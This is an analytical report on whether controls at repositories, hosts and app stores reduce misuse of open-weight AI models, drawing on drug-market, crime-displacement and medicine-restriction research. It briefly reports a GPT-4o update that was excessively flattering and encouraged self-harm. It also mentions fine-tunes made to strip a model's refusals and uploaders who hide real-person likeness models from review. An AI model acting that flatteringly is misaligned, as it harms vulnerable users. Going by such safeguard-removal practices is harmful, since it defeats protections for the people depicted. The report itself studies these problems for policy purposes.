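# Whether controls at the point of distribution work for openly released AI models

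## How do openly released models reach users, and where can distribution be controlled?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Anyone who has the weights can run, change and share the model without asking the developer, but most people get such models through a few websites, hosting companies and app stores, each of which can decline to carry a given model. A distribution control is a rule or action that targets one of these channels rather than the model's developer or user. Governments already use such controls on physical goods, for example by limiting how many painkillers a pharmacy may sell at once or requiring gun dealers to check their customers. Their effect on model files is much less clear, because a file costs nothing to copy and may reappear on a second site after the first has deleted it.

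### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Volunteers commonly publish compressed ("quantized") copies at about half a byte per weight, which take up 4 or 5 gigabytes and run on a good laptop. A developer who has published the file cannot recall it or see what people do with it.

A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further or altered for a specific purpose. The purpose is often routine, such as sorting invoices, but sometimes it is to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Uploaders tend to label that second kind "uncensored" or "abliterated".

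An adapter does a similar job with fewer resources. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small correction to them. Suppose the model contains a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. The adapter might hold two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the software uses W + BA wherever it would have used W. Together, the thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. An amateur with enough photographs of one person can make an adapter that lets an image model generate that person's face.

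### From the developer to the user

A developer can decide who receives a model's weights until the first copy gets out, after which it can refuse practically no one. Meta offered the first version of Llama, its family of language models, only to researchers. Gorwa and Veale recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024) that people who objected to this limit soon put the weights on BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no central site holds it. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, more widely, through a repository and behind a sign-up form.

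Users upload and download models on sites called repositories, the largest of which is Hugging Face. It held about 300,000 models in August 2023. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 of its models up to December 2024. By September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

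GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, according to a Stanford figure that the Open Source Initiative cites in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Many of those projects will contain code but no weights. Civitai, which specialises in image models, is smaller, but in August 2023 it drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month and appeared to offer tens of thousands of fine-tunes. It reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time.

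Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on the site account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Staff could examine the top 200 by hand, but not the millions of others. Rarely downloaded models can still do harm, since a fine-tune made to abuse one person needs only one user.

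Other people then copy and rework what the developer uploaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the major models for others. By Hugging Face's count, developers with no company behind them accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. Based on figures from a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, there are roughly 32,000 reworked versions of Llama and 151,448 of Qwen, the rival family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any of these intermediaries may decline to pass a model on, but it can still reach users if one of them is willing. The same is true when people re-upload a model unchanged. After Civitai banned models of real people, a reporter for 404 Media found many of them on Hugging Face, as described in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models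 of Real People*.

The last step is running the model, which on a home computer takes a free program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Hugging Face lets visitors filter its catalogue by compatible program. In 2026 it added a hardware filter, which shows which models will fit a particular machine, even to people without an account. Once the download has finished, the user can run the model without going through any company.

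With hosted inference, the model stays on a company's servers and the user only sends requests. The host can refuse to load a model, block requests, close accounts and keep a record of what people ask for. A phone app may run a small model on the phone or pass requests to a host. Either way, Apple or Google can remove the app from its store, and a payment company can stop handling the developer's subscriptions.

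### The controls and what they leave open

Removing a model is the most drastic step a repository can take under its content policy, and staff usually try something milder. According to the clause reproduced in *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face may respond to a report by asking the uploader for changes, taking the model out of its rankings, tagging it as unsuitable for some audiences, disabling access or closing the account. A model that has only lost its ranking is still available to anyone with the link, so hiding it this way keeps it from people who browse but hardly hinders those who already know which model they want.

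Gating lets a model's author set conditions for downloading it. On Hugging Face, users must share their username and email address with the author, who can ask further questions, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. How strict the gate is depends on the author. When an organisation gates a group of models together, the default setting approves every request automatically unless someone switches on manual review, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains. Meta reviews requests for Llama, which can take a few days according to its *Hugging Face* download page. But marketplaces did not verify the contact details people entered, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that an unverified gate may be "friction theatre". Such a gate may still put off casual visitors, but it does not control copies that approved users pass on.

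Licence terms can forbid certain uses of a model, but they don't prevent people from downloading it. Under OpenRAIL, a family of licences that Hugging Face has promoted, users lose their rights if, for example, they try to predict criminality or make realistic images of real people without disclosing that they are AI-generated. Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the breach and acting on it, which seldom happens when the model is on a private computer. Licences do have force on repositories, where they can be grounds for removing a model, though the results can be odd. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently produced audio of Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". GitHub had received a Chinese request about similar voice models in 2021, and many of those remained accessible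 from Europe.

If a repository refuses to moderate at all, pressure can move to the companies it depends on. Gorwa and Veale list app stores, community sites such as Reddit and Discord, web hosts, advertising markets and payment services. Together these could push a site off the ordinary web and onto Tor, an anonymity network that fewer people know how to use. Gorwa and Veale also describe a response already under way in 2023, a marketplace named Shoggoth that runs peer to peer so that there is no host to pressure.

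Legal bans can reach further than any company's policy, because a ban on possession covers the file on a private computer as well as the site that supplied it. British law on child abuse imagery covers "pseudo-photographs", including data that could be converted into one, and Gorwa and Veale argue that some generative models would qualify. The law they examined in England and Wales on sexual images of adults dealt with the images themselves, and it was unsettled when, if ever, a model counted as equivalent to the images it could make. European platform law reserved its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which left out GitHub, with a reported 11 to 12 million.

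### Why a model is harder to moderate than a picture

Models are harder to moderate than photographs because a moderator has to run a model to see what it produces, and even then sees only the outputs that somebody thought to ask for. Yet models do contain the kind of material that platforms have always had to police. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text and can reproduce it. Image models can reproduce a face or a style without storing any one picture of it. Checking the training data would help, but it is stated for only 14 per cent of models on Hugging Face, according to a study that Choksi and colleagues cite.

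Models are also general tools, which makes it harder for a hosting platform to decide what to restrict. In 2022 the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, had the model post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model up with more disclaimers and without the features that let visitors try it in one click. Staff eventually blocked all access, and one employee explained that they had found no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. A user objected that "a model is a tool", which is fair up to a point, because the same file could help someone detect hate speech or produce it.

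Gorwa and Veale distinguish three standards a moderator could use to judge a model: the use its maker intended, the misuse that has occurred, and the misuse that is likely given what the model can do. Intent is the easiest to assess, because a model's title and description often reveal it, but it is also the easiest to disguise. Assessing past misuse requires monitoring what happens outside the repository, and assessing likely misuse requires foresight. Few repositories have staff for either. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face says it considers a model's origin, how its developers have handled it and how people have used it, which mixes these standards without ranking them.

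That distinction helps explain GitHub's decisions. DeepNude, a 2019 program that replaced the clothes in a photograph with a naked body, worked only on images of women and had no other plausible purpose. GitHub removed the copies that users posted. It left up a face-swapping project that people could use for satire as well as fake pornography, though for about a year it required visitors to log in before downloading. A similar dispute arose in 2021, when security researchers objected to GitHub deleting code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server. Hackers were already using those flaws, but defenders also publish such code to test their own systems. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule covering cases where its own servers deliver malware in a live attack.

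Civitai's 2023 rules banned sexual depictions of real people, but the site still carried models of celebrities' faces and a great many models for pornography. A user could download one of each and combine them at home to make the images the rules banned. New images made with a likeness model went to a human reviewer only if the uploader had declared that the model represented a real person. Some uploaders hid the likeness behind a code word instead.

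All of this comes from policies, terms of service and forum threads, and the cases end in 2023. It is good evidence of how repositories make decisions, but Gorwa and Veale did not set out to measure whether fewer people were harmed as a result.

### Availability, acquisition, use and harm

Availability means that people who look for a model can find somewhere to get it. Acquisition means that they do get it, by downloading the file or opening an account with a service that runs it. Use is what they then do with it and how often, and harm is what happens to other people as a result. A control can change one of these without changing the others, or lower one while raising another. When Civitai began removing models of celebrities in 2023, it made them less available but also prompted one user to acquire more of them. The user wrote of having spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on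 a personal list of favourites, in case they disappeared.

Most reporting on models measures only availability, because anyone can count the pages on a website. For example, several copies of DeepNude were still on GitHub in late 2023, four years after the first removals. This shows that the ban did not keep every copy off the site, but not how many people found the copies or whether the ban reduced the number of victims.

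Download counts are only a rough measure of how many people obtain a model, though *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, calls them the standard gauge of adoption. According to its *Models Download Stats* page, Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for certain files, so an automated pipeline that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The counts also miss copies shared by BitTorrent or memory stick. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* therefore treats downloads as a sign of distribution and developer activity, not as a direct measure of production use.

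Running a model on a private computer leaves no public trace, so estimates of this use have to come from surveys, seized devices or the outputs people post. Measuring harm requires different evidence, such as reports from victims or police records. Those records also have to cover more than the restricted site, since people who can no longer get a model there may get it elsewhere.

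## What decides whether a restriction reduces use or moves it elsewhere?

Someone who finds that a repository has removed a model can give up, look for it on another site or settle for a similar one. Economists and criminologists have long studied comparable choices by drug users and burglars. Many of their theories assume that people keep using something as long as it is worth more to them than its price plus the hassle of getting it, which includes the time, skill and risk involved.

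### Price, hassle and the next-best source

A person uses a good when v > p + h, where v is what the good is worth to that person, p is its price and h is the hassle cost. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) applies the same idea to drugs, where the "full price" to a user is the street price plus whatever the user loses through inconvenience or punishment. Downloading an open-weight model is usually free, so a restriction on its distribution has to work through h.

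People with several sources for a model will normally use the easiest, so closing that source can add no more than the extra effort of using the next easiest. Suppose a model takes five minutes to get from a large repository and fifteen from a lesser-known site. Even complete removal from the repository adds only ten minutes. People who would spend five minutes on getting the model but not fifteen give up, and the rest move to the other site. The same restriction therefore reduces some use and displaces some, in proportions that depend on how many people are in each group. The extra time also differs from person to person, because a fifteen-minute job for a programmer may take a whole evening for someone who has never typed a command.

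The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker and colleagues put it at about minus one-half for illegal drugs, though they warn that no estimate is reliable. At that value, a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by about 5 per cent but raises total spending by about the same percentage, because the remaining buyers pay more. The extra spending draws more resources into the drug trade even as drug use falls. Something similar could happen with paid services, such as subscription apps that make sexual images, but there is no obvious equivalent for a free file.

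Restrictions also affect suppliers. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Reuter and Mark Kleiman treated drug dealers as profit-seeking businesspeople who want compensation for their risks and pass the cost on to customers. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, illustrate this with seizures. If police seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and the price has to cover the lost half-kilogram. They also note that a courier company would take a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in price on its way into the United States.

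The theory has been less successful at predicting the effects of tougher enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, yet the price fell to a quarter of its earlier level. They conclude that illegality with modest enforcement produces most of the effect, and that more enforcement against an established market adds little. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, also found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further, although they had few studies to draw on. If the same is true of AI models, removing one from the mainstream sites would achieve most of what controls on distribution can, and removing it from smaller sites would add much less.

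Two features of model sharing fit this theory badly. Volunteers upload models for free, so making uploading riskier leads them to carry on or stop, not to raise a price. And a website can serve practically everyone who visits it. Becker and colleagues advise governments to pursue marginal suppliers, the small and financially weak ones with the highest costs, because driving them out raises the market price when efficient producers cannot easily expand. But all users can get model files from the easiest site still open, so removing obscure mirrors achieves almost nothing until that site restricts access too.

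### Why harm can fall by less than use

Suppose 10,000 people misuse a model each month, and a restriction makes access take half an hour. Of these, 6,000 give up, 3,000 persist because the model is still worth half an hour to them, and 1,000 would do anything to get it. Suppose also that the more determined people do more harm, with each person in the three groups causing 1, 2 and 10 units respectively.

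| Group | People | Harm per head | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Persist | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Would do anything | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 22,000 | 16,000 |

Use falls by 60 per cent, but harm falls by only 27 per cent. If a second site offers access in ten minutes, and half of those who gave up will spend that long, use is then down by 30 per cent and harm by 14 per cent, even though the original site has lost all its misusers. The result could be worse if the people who persist end up somewhere they learn to do more damage. A 37.5 per cent rise in their harm per head would cancel the entire original reduction in harm.

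These numbers are invented, but drug markets have a similar imbalance. Caulkins and Reuter cite an estimate that the relatively small group of "hard core" cocaine users accounts for 84 per cent of spending on the drug. They suggest that light users and beginners may respond more to price, although the evidence is weak. With AI models, it is less clear that determined misusers do most of the harm. That seems a fair guess for cyberattacks, where a skilled attacker can reach many victims, but a poor one for sexual deepfakes. A teenager who would never spend half an hour looking for a tool can still seriously harm a classmate with one that takes two minutes. If every misuser in the example did equal harm, harm would fall by the full 60 per cent.

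### How often crime moves

Some criminologists have held that displacement is inevitable. The criminologist Geoffrey Barnes calls the theories behind this view "hydraulic" because they treat offenders as almost compelled to offend. In these theories, blocking one crime leads to another, much as damming a stream sends the water elsewhere.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, assume instead that offenders choose. Each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", such as its payoffs, its risks and the skills it demands, that attract some people and not others. In their account, a person whose preferred crime becomes harder will switch only if another offers something similar on acceptable terms. A shoplifter who finds the shop guarded does not necessarily take up burglary. By the same reasoning, whether restricting a model moves use elsewhere depends on what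 the user wanted. Someone targeting an ex-partner cannot substitute an adapter that reproduces a different person's face, but may be able to use an app that undresses the person in any photograph.

A restriction can also reduce crime beyond the place or product it covers, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or decide the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort. For example, uploaders who see one repository ban models of real people might stop making them because they assume other repositories will follow.

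In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for example through better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations allowed some check for displacement (crime moving elsewhere) or diffusion (the benefit spreading beyond the measure's target), and these contained 574 separate checks. Two reviewers judged the evidence "consistent with" displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and with diffusion in 27 per cent. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the sizes of the effects, and in those, displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

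The review is good evidence against the hydraulic view, but its two headline figures combine kinds of displacement that had different results. In the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's published breakdown, nearly half of the checks tested whether crime moved to another place. Displacement appeared in 23 per cent of these and diffusion in 37 per cent. In the other 300 checks, which tested for changes in the type of crime, target, method or timing, displacement was more common, at about 28 per cent compared with about 17 per cent for diffusion. Only 49 checks concerned a change of method, which may be the closest parallel to switching from one AI tool to another.

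These percentages are also shares of checks, not of crimes, and an evaluation limited to neighbouring streets would have missed a burglar who moved across town. Distance is another reason not to apply the figures to websites, because a burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar area and learn its risks, whereas a person looking for a model can reach another site with one search.

### Mirrors and the odds of removing them all

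Files raise a difficulty that burglary does not, because one missed copy can supply everybody. Suppose 20 sites each hold a copy of a model, and each independently removes it with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 remove it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so at least one copy survives about 88 per cent of the time. To bring that below 5 per cent, each site would have to remove its copy with a probability of about 0.997, which is far more reliable than moderation usually is.

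This result depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is removed independently. If the 20 copies sat with only four hosts, each with a 0.9 probability of removing everything it held, the chance that a copy survived would be 34 per cent. With a single host it would be 10 per cent. Real copies fall somewhere between full independence and a single host, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attributes 45 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories it counted to ten actors. However, the calculation ignores private copies, any of which can be uploaded again after a site has removed the public ones.

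The classic account of this problem is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, which Biddle, England and colleagues wrote at Microsoft in the early 2000s, when the files were mostly songs. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share digital files, from peer-to-peer programs to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some users will always obtain a popular file in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, any popular file will leak and spread, and Biddle and colleagues doubted that anyone could reverse this in the long run.

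Biddle and colleagues also identified what a file-sharing network needs: ways to add and transmit files, devices to play them on, storage, and a means of search. Legal action had mostly targeted search, with partial success. Without a shared index, people can only find what their own contacts hold. They expected small groups of friends to remain very good at supplying the 20 most popular titles, since almost any group would include someone who had them.

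A model with its safeguards removed probably can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it. An adapter trained on photographs of a private individual may exist in only two or three copies, and removing those could make it hard for a stranger to find. But its maker still has the photographs and can train another.

### Six conditions for reducing use

The cost model, the displacement research and the calculations about mirrors suggest six conditions under which a restriction should reduce use more than it moves it elsewhere. These are hypotheses, and a restriction may meet only some of the conditions.

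1. There are few suppliers, and they are slow to replace. Size matters as well as number. Caulkins and Reuter point out that if a drug market grows tenfold while enforcement grows only fivefold, the risk to each dealer halves. In a very small market, buyers and sellers also have trouble finding each other. This suggests acting early, though the evidence is thin because hardly anyone collects data on markets that never grew.

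2. People use the good up, or need a continuing service. A heroin user has to buy again within days and meets the restriction each time. Someone who has already downloaded a model never meets it again, while a customer of hosted inference meets it with every request.

3. Users have no close substitute. A model with thousands of near-equivalents, as Llama has, is a poor target. Substitutes can also be of a different kind, as when a website does the job of a downloaded file.

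4. Most users are casual. The thing is worth only a little more to them than it costs, so a small rise in hassle is enough to make them stop.

5. All the main channels close together. Closing three of four equally convenient sites leaves the cost of access where it was. The fourth closure may achieve more than the other three combined, which makes partial campaigns look useless even when a complete one would work.

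6. The delay is long relative to the product's useful life. Two months' delay removes a sixth of the use of a model that people would otherwise use for a year, but only a sixtieth if they would use it for ten years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. That pace shortens the period in which any one model is worth seeking out, but it also soon brings a substitute. Some misuses barely age at all, and a model that could make a convincing fake photograph in 2024 still can.

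### Are drugs and guns a fair comparison?

A serious objection to drawing any lessons about models from drugs or guns is that copying weights costs almost nothing and running them does not use them up. Drug users eventually run out after police arrest their supplier, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using it and passing it on after a repository deletes it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

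The objection is stronger against the comparison with drugs than against the one with guns, because guns are durable too. A country that restricts new sales still has all the guns its people already own. But unlike a gun, a file costs far less to copy than to produce, and its owner can give it away and still have it.

The usual reply is that getting the file was never the main obstacle, because a person also needs a computer that can run the model, the skill to set it up and the patience to fix it when it fails. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service for a model can make it "much less accessible", even though nobody can reliably stop people from using existing copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control left after release, but that does not show that controls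 there are effective. Convenience also mattered for films. Biddle and colleagues noted that, at the speeds of the time, downloading one illegally took so long that only very determined or price-sensitive people would bother when they could rent it for a few dollars.

Faster connections later removed much of that inconvenience, and compressed models, free software and Hugging Face's hardware filter are already making models easier to run. If skill and hardware stop being scarce, a restriction will only be able to increase the time it takes to find the model. For now, the reply seems right about casual users but wrong about skilled ones. The comparison with drugs should therefore hold best for apps and hosted inference, where users have to keep coming back, and worst for skilled users who already have the file.

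### Telling reduction from displacement

Downloads from a restricted site fall whether users give up or move to another site, so they cannot show whether the restriction reduced overall use. A better measure is the net effect, which is the fall in downloads from the restricted site minus the rise everywhere else. Suppose a site would have had 1,000 downloads of a type of model but has 200 after a ban, while other sites would have had 500 but have 900. The net effect is a reduction of 800 − 400 = 400 downloads. Nobody observes how many downloads there would have been without the ban, but researchers have two main ways of estimating this.

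An interrupted time series uses the affected channel's own past. The researcher fits a line to many monthly counts before the restriction, extends it, and measures how far the later counts depart from it. In its simplest form the equation is

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where Y is the count in month t, T is the month the restriction began, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The number a is the starting level and b the existing trend. The number c measures a sudden jump or drop, and d measures a change in the trend, so a ban that works at first and then wears off would have a negative c and a positive d. The method needs a long and fairly steady run of earlier data. It can mislead if something else happened in the same month, such as the release of a better model. Advance notice causes trouble too, because people who hoard before a ban, like the Civitai user who spent an hour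 downloading celebrity models, raise the counts just before it and make the later drop look larger.

A synthetic control uses other places or products for the comparison. Suppose one country restricts an app and 20 others do not. The researcher weights the 20 so that their weighted average closely follows the first country's figures before the restriction. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The gap that opens after the restriction is the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for each of the other 20 countries as if it had imposed the restriction. If the real gap is the largest of the 21, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 21.

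This method fails if displaced users end up in the comparison group. Suppose sites A and B each have 100 misusers, A imposes a ban, and 40 people move from A to B. Site A now has 60 and site B has 140. A researcher who uses B as the comparison will report that the ban cut misuse by 80, when the true fall at A is 40 and the net effect is zero. The comparison group therefore has to be somewhere displaced users are unlikely to go, such as an unrelated category of model, and the researcher has to measure their likely destinations separately.

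Researchers do not need to guess where users went if they can measure the final harm across all channels. Total deaths by suicide, for example, include deaths among people who switched methods. However, the effect of restricting one channel can be hard to detect in a total. If a site accounts for 5 per cent of all misuse and a ban halves misuse through that site with no displacement, the total falls by only 2.5 per cent, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

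The length of the follow-up also matters, because suppliers need time to adapt. Caulkins and Reuter report that prices return to their earlier level within a year or two of most disruptions to drug markets. Many of those disruptions would have looked like lasting successes in an evaluation that ended after three months.

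## What happened when medicines were restricted at the pharmacy?

Governments have restricted several lawful medicines at the point of sale. Researchers can track harm as well as sales because coroners, hospitals and poisons lines record overdoses. The results range from a long fall in deaths after Britain reduced the size of paracetamol packets to a net rise in deaths after an American company changed a widely misused painkiller.

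### Smaller packets of paracetamol

In September 1998 Britain limited packets of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. An untreated overdose can cause fatal liver damage. Survivors often told interviewers that they had acted on impulse and taken tablets already in the house, which suggested that smaller packets would leave less within reach. The law did not stop people from buying packets at several shops.

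Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used an interrupted time series to study deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009, covering 23 quarters before the 1998 law on pack sizes and 45 after it. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. After the law, there were on average 17 fewer deaths a quarter than the earlier trend predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43 per cent, or 765 deaths over the whole period. Part of that estimate depends on assuming that a rise in deaths before 1998 would have continued; when they assumed that deaths would have levelled off, the fall was 35 per cent. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61 per cent, although that result was not statistically significant on the more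 cautious assumption, and the number of transplants did not clearly change.

People kept taking paracetamol overdoses after the law. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports that hospital visits in Oxford for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 after it. The same research group had found earlier that people took fewer tablets per overdose once the packets shrank. The law therefore seems to have reduced harm without reducing the number of overdoses. This also limits how many people could have switched to other methods, since those still overdosing on paracetamol had not. Hawton and colleagues could not measure switching directly, but suicides by all methods fell over the same years.

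That wider fall in suicide is also the main reason to doubt the result. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) compared deaths from paracetamol with deaths from other causes between 1993 and 2004. The paracetamol death rate dropped by 2.69 per million when the law began, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, and the paper concluded that there was little evidence of an extra effect from the packet limits. Aspirin is a weak comparison because the same law limited aspirin packets. Antidepressants are a better one, since they were available only on prescription and the law did not cover them. A commentary, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), replied that readers might well find this conclusion puzzling,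 since average paracetamol deaths had dropped from 212 a year to 154.

Morgan and colleagues had only 12 annual figures for each cause of death. Hawton and colleagues had quarterly figures and five more years of data, and their estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for the 25 per cent fall in other drug poisonings. But when they moved the starting point back to January 1998, when smaller packets began to appear, they still found a decline, though no sudden drop. The law probably saved lives, but some of the estimated 765 fewer deaths may be due to the general fall in suicide.

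Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Researchers found no effect on deaths in Scotland. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (2025) puts hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning there at about 5,800 a year. Ireland set tighter limits than Britain in 2001, with 24 tablets in pharmacies, 12 in other shops and one packet per sale. Yet Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between Ireland and England. People who overdosed in Ireland generally took more packets' worth, so it is doubtful that shops kept to the one-packet rule.

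### Codeine on prescription only

Australia went further with codeine, an opioid that its pharmacies sold without a prescription in low-strength products, some mixed with paracetamol or ibuprofen. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* reports that codeine-related deaths rose from 3.5 to 8.7 per million people between 2000 and 2009, and that nearly half were accidental overdoses. In December 2016 the government announced that products with up to 15 milligrams per dose would need a prescription starting in February 2018.

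In *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues examined monthly calls about deliberate opioid overdoses to the New South Wales poisons line, which takes half of the country's poisoning calls. They excluded the 13 months between the rule's announcement and its start, when patients and doctors might already have been adjusting. Calls involving codeine fell by 50.8 per cent when the rule took effect (95 per cent confidence interval 22.6 to 79.0), with no sign of a rebound over the next 12 months. Sales of low-strength codeine fell by 87.3 per cent.

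Cairns and colleagues also checked whether people had switched to the most likely substitutes. Sales of high-strength codeine, which had always needed a prescription, did not rise, and calls about all opioids together fell by 35.8 per cent. Calls about opioids other than codeine fell by an estimated 4.4 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 33 per cent fall to a 24 per cent rise, so the study could have missed a moderate shift to other opioids. The fall in all opioid calls is more reassuring because it includes calls about anyone who switched.

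Sales figures can mislead if people hoard or share a drug, and testing sewage avoids that problem. *A wastewater-based evaluation of the effectiveness of codeine control measures in Australia* (2022) estimates that codeine consumption fell by about 37 per cent. The two results are consistent if low-strength products supplied roughly two-fifths of the codeine Australians took and use of stronger products did not change.

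Some buyers moved to milder painkillers. *Changes in sales of analgesics to pharmacies after codeine was rescheduled* (Schaffer, Cairns and colleagues, 2020) tracked sales of other medicines. UNSW's account of the work, *Over-the-counter painkiller sales up after codeine rescheduling*, describes a dramatic increase for products with similar pain-relieving effects and attributes it partly to heavier marketing. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*, however, followed a group of regular codeine users and found that their doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen were lower a year after the change than before it. One likely reason is that their codeine tablets had also contained these drugs. Too much paracetamol or ibuprofen can injure the liver, stomach or kidneys, but neither carries codeine's risk of dependence, so those who switched were mostly moving to something less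 dangerous.

### OxyContin and heroin

The best-documented case of people switching to something worse began with a change to the product, not to how pharmacies sold it. OxyContin, an American prescription painkiller, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill crushed it to get the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that version, and four days later began shipping one that turned gummy when crushed. Doctors could still prescribe OxyContin, and pharmacies sold it at the same price.

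For someone who snorted or injected the drug, however, the effect was much like a ban on the old pill in every pharmacy in the country. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that the case is also useful for research because no other supplier could bring the old pill back. What followed therefore shows how users reacted when no new sellers filled the gap.

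Alpert and colleagues compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse was between 2004 and 2009, because they expected the new pill to have the largest effect where misuse was highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Starting the year after the change, they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Nationally, reported OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths, because the extra heroin deaths roughly offset the fall in deaths from other opioids.

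Evans, Lieber and Power reached the same conclusion from monthly data in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018). They used a statistical test to estimate the month in which each trend changed. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of seven other opioids showed a similar downturn that quarter, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Evans and colleagues calculated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

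This could have happened even if most OxyContin users didn't switch. In a survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33 per cent of 153 users in treatment had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. So a little under a quarter of the whole group had switched to heroin, which is more dangerous.

Some researchers dispute how much of the heroin epidemic to blame on the pill. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites evidence that some users had switched before 2010. That slow rise does not explain why the trend turned so sharply within a month of the change. The 80 per cent figure is less certain, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country. Florida was also closing "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids freely, in 2010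 and 2011, but Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the state.

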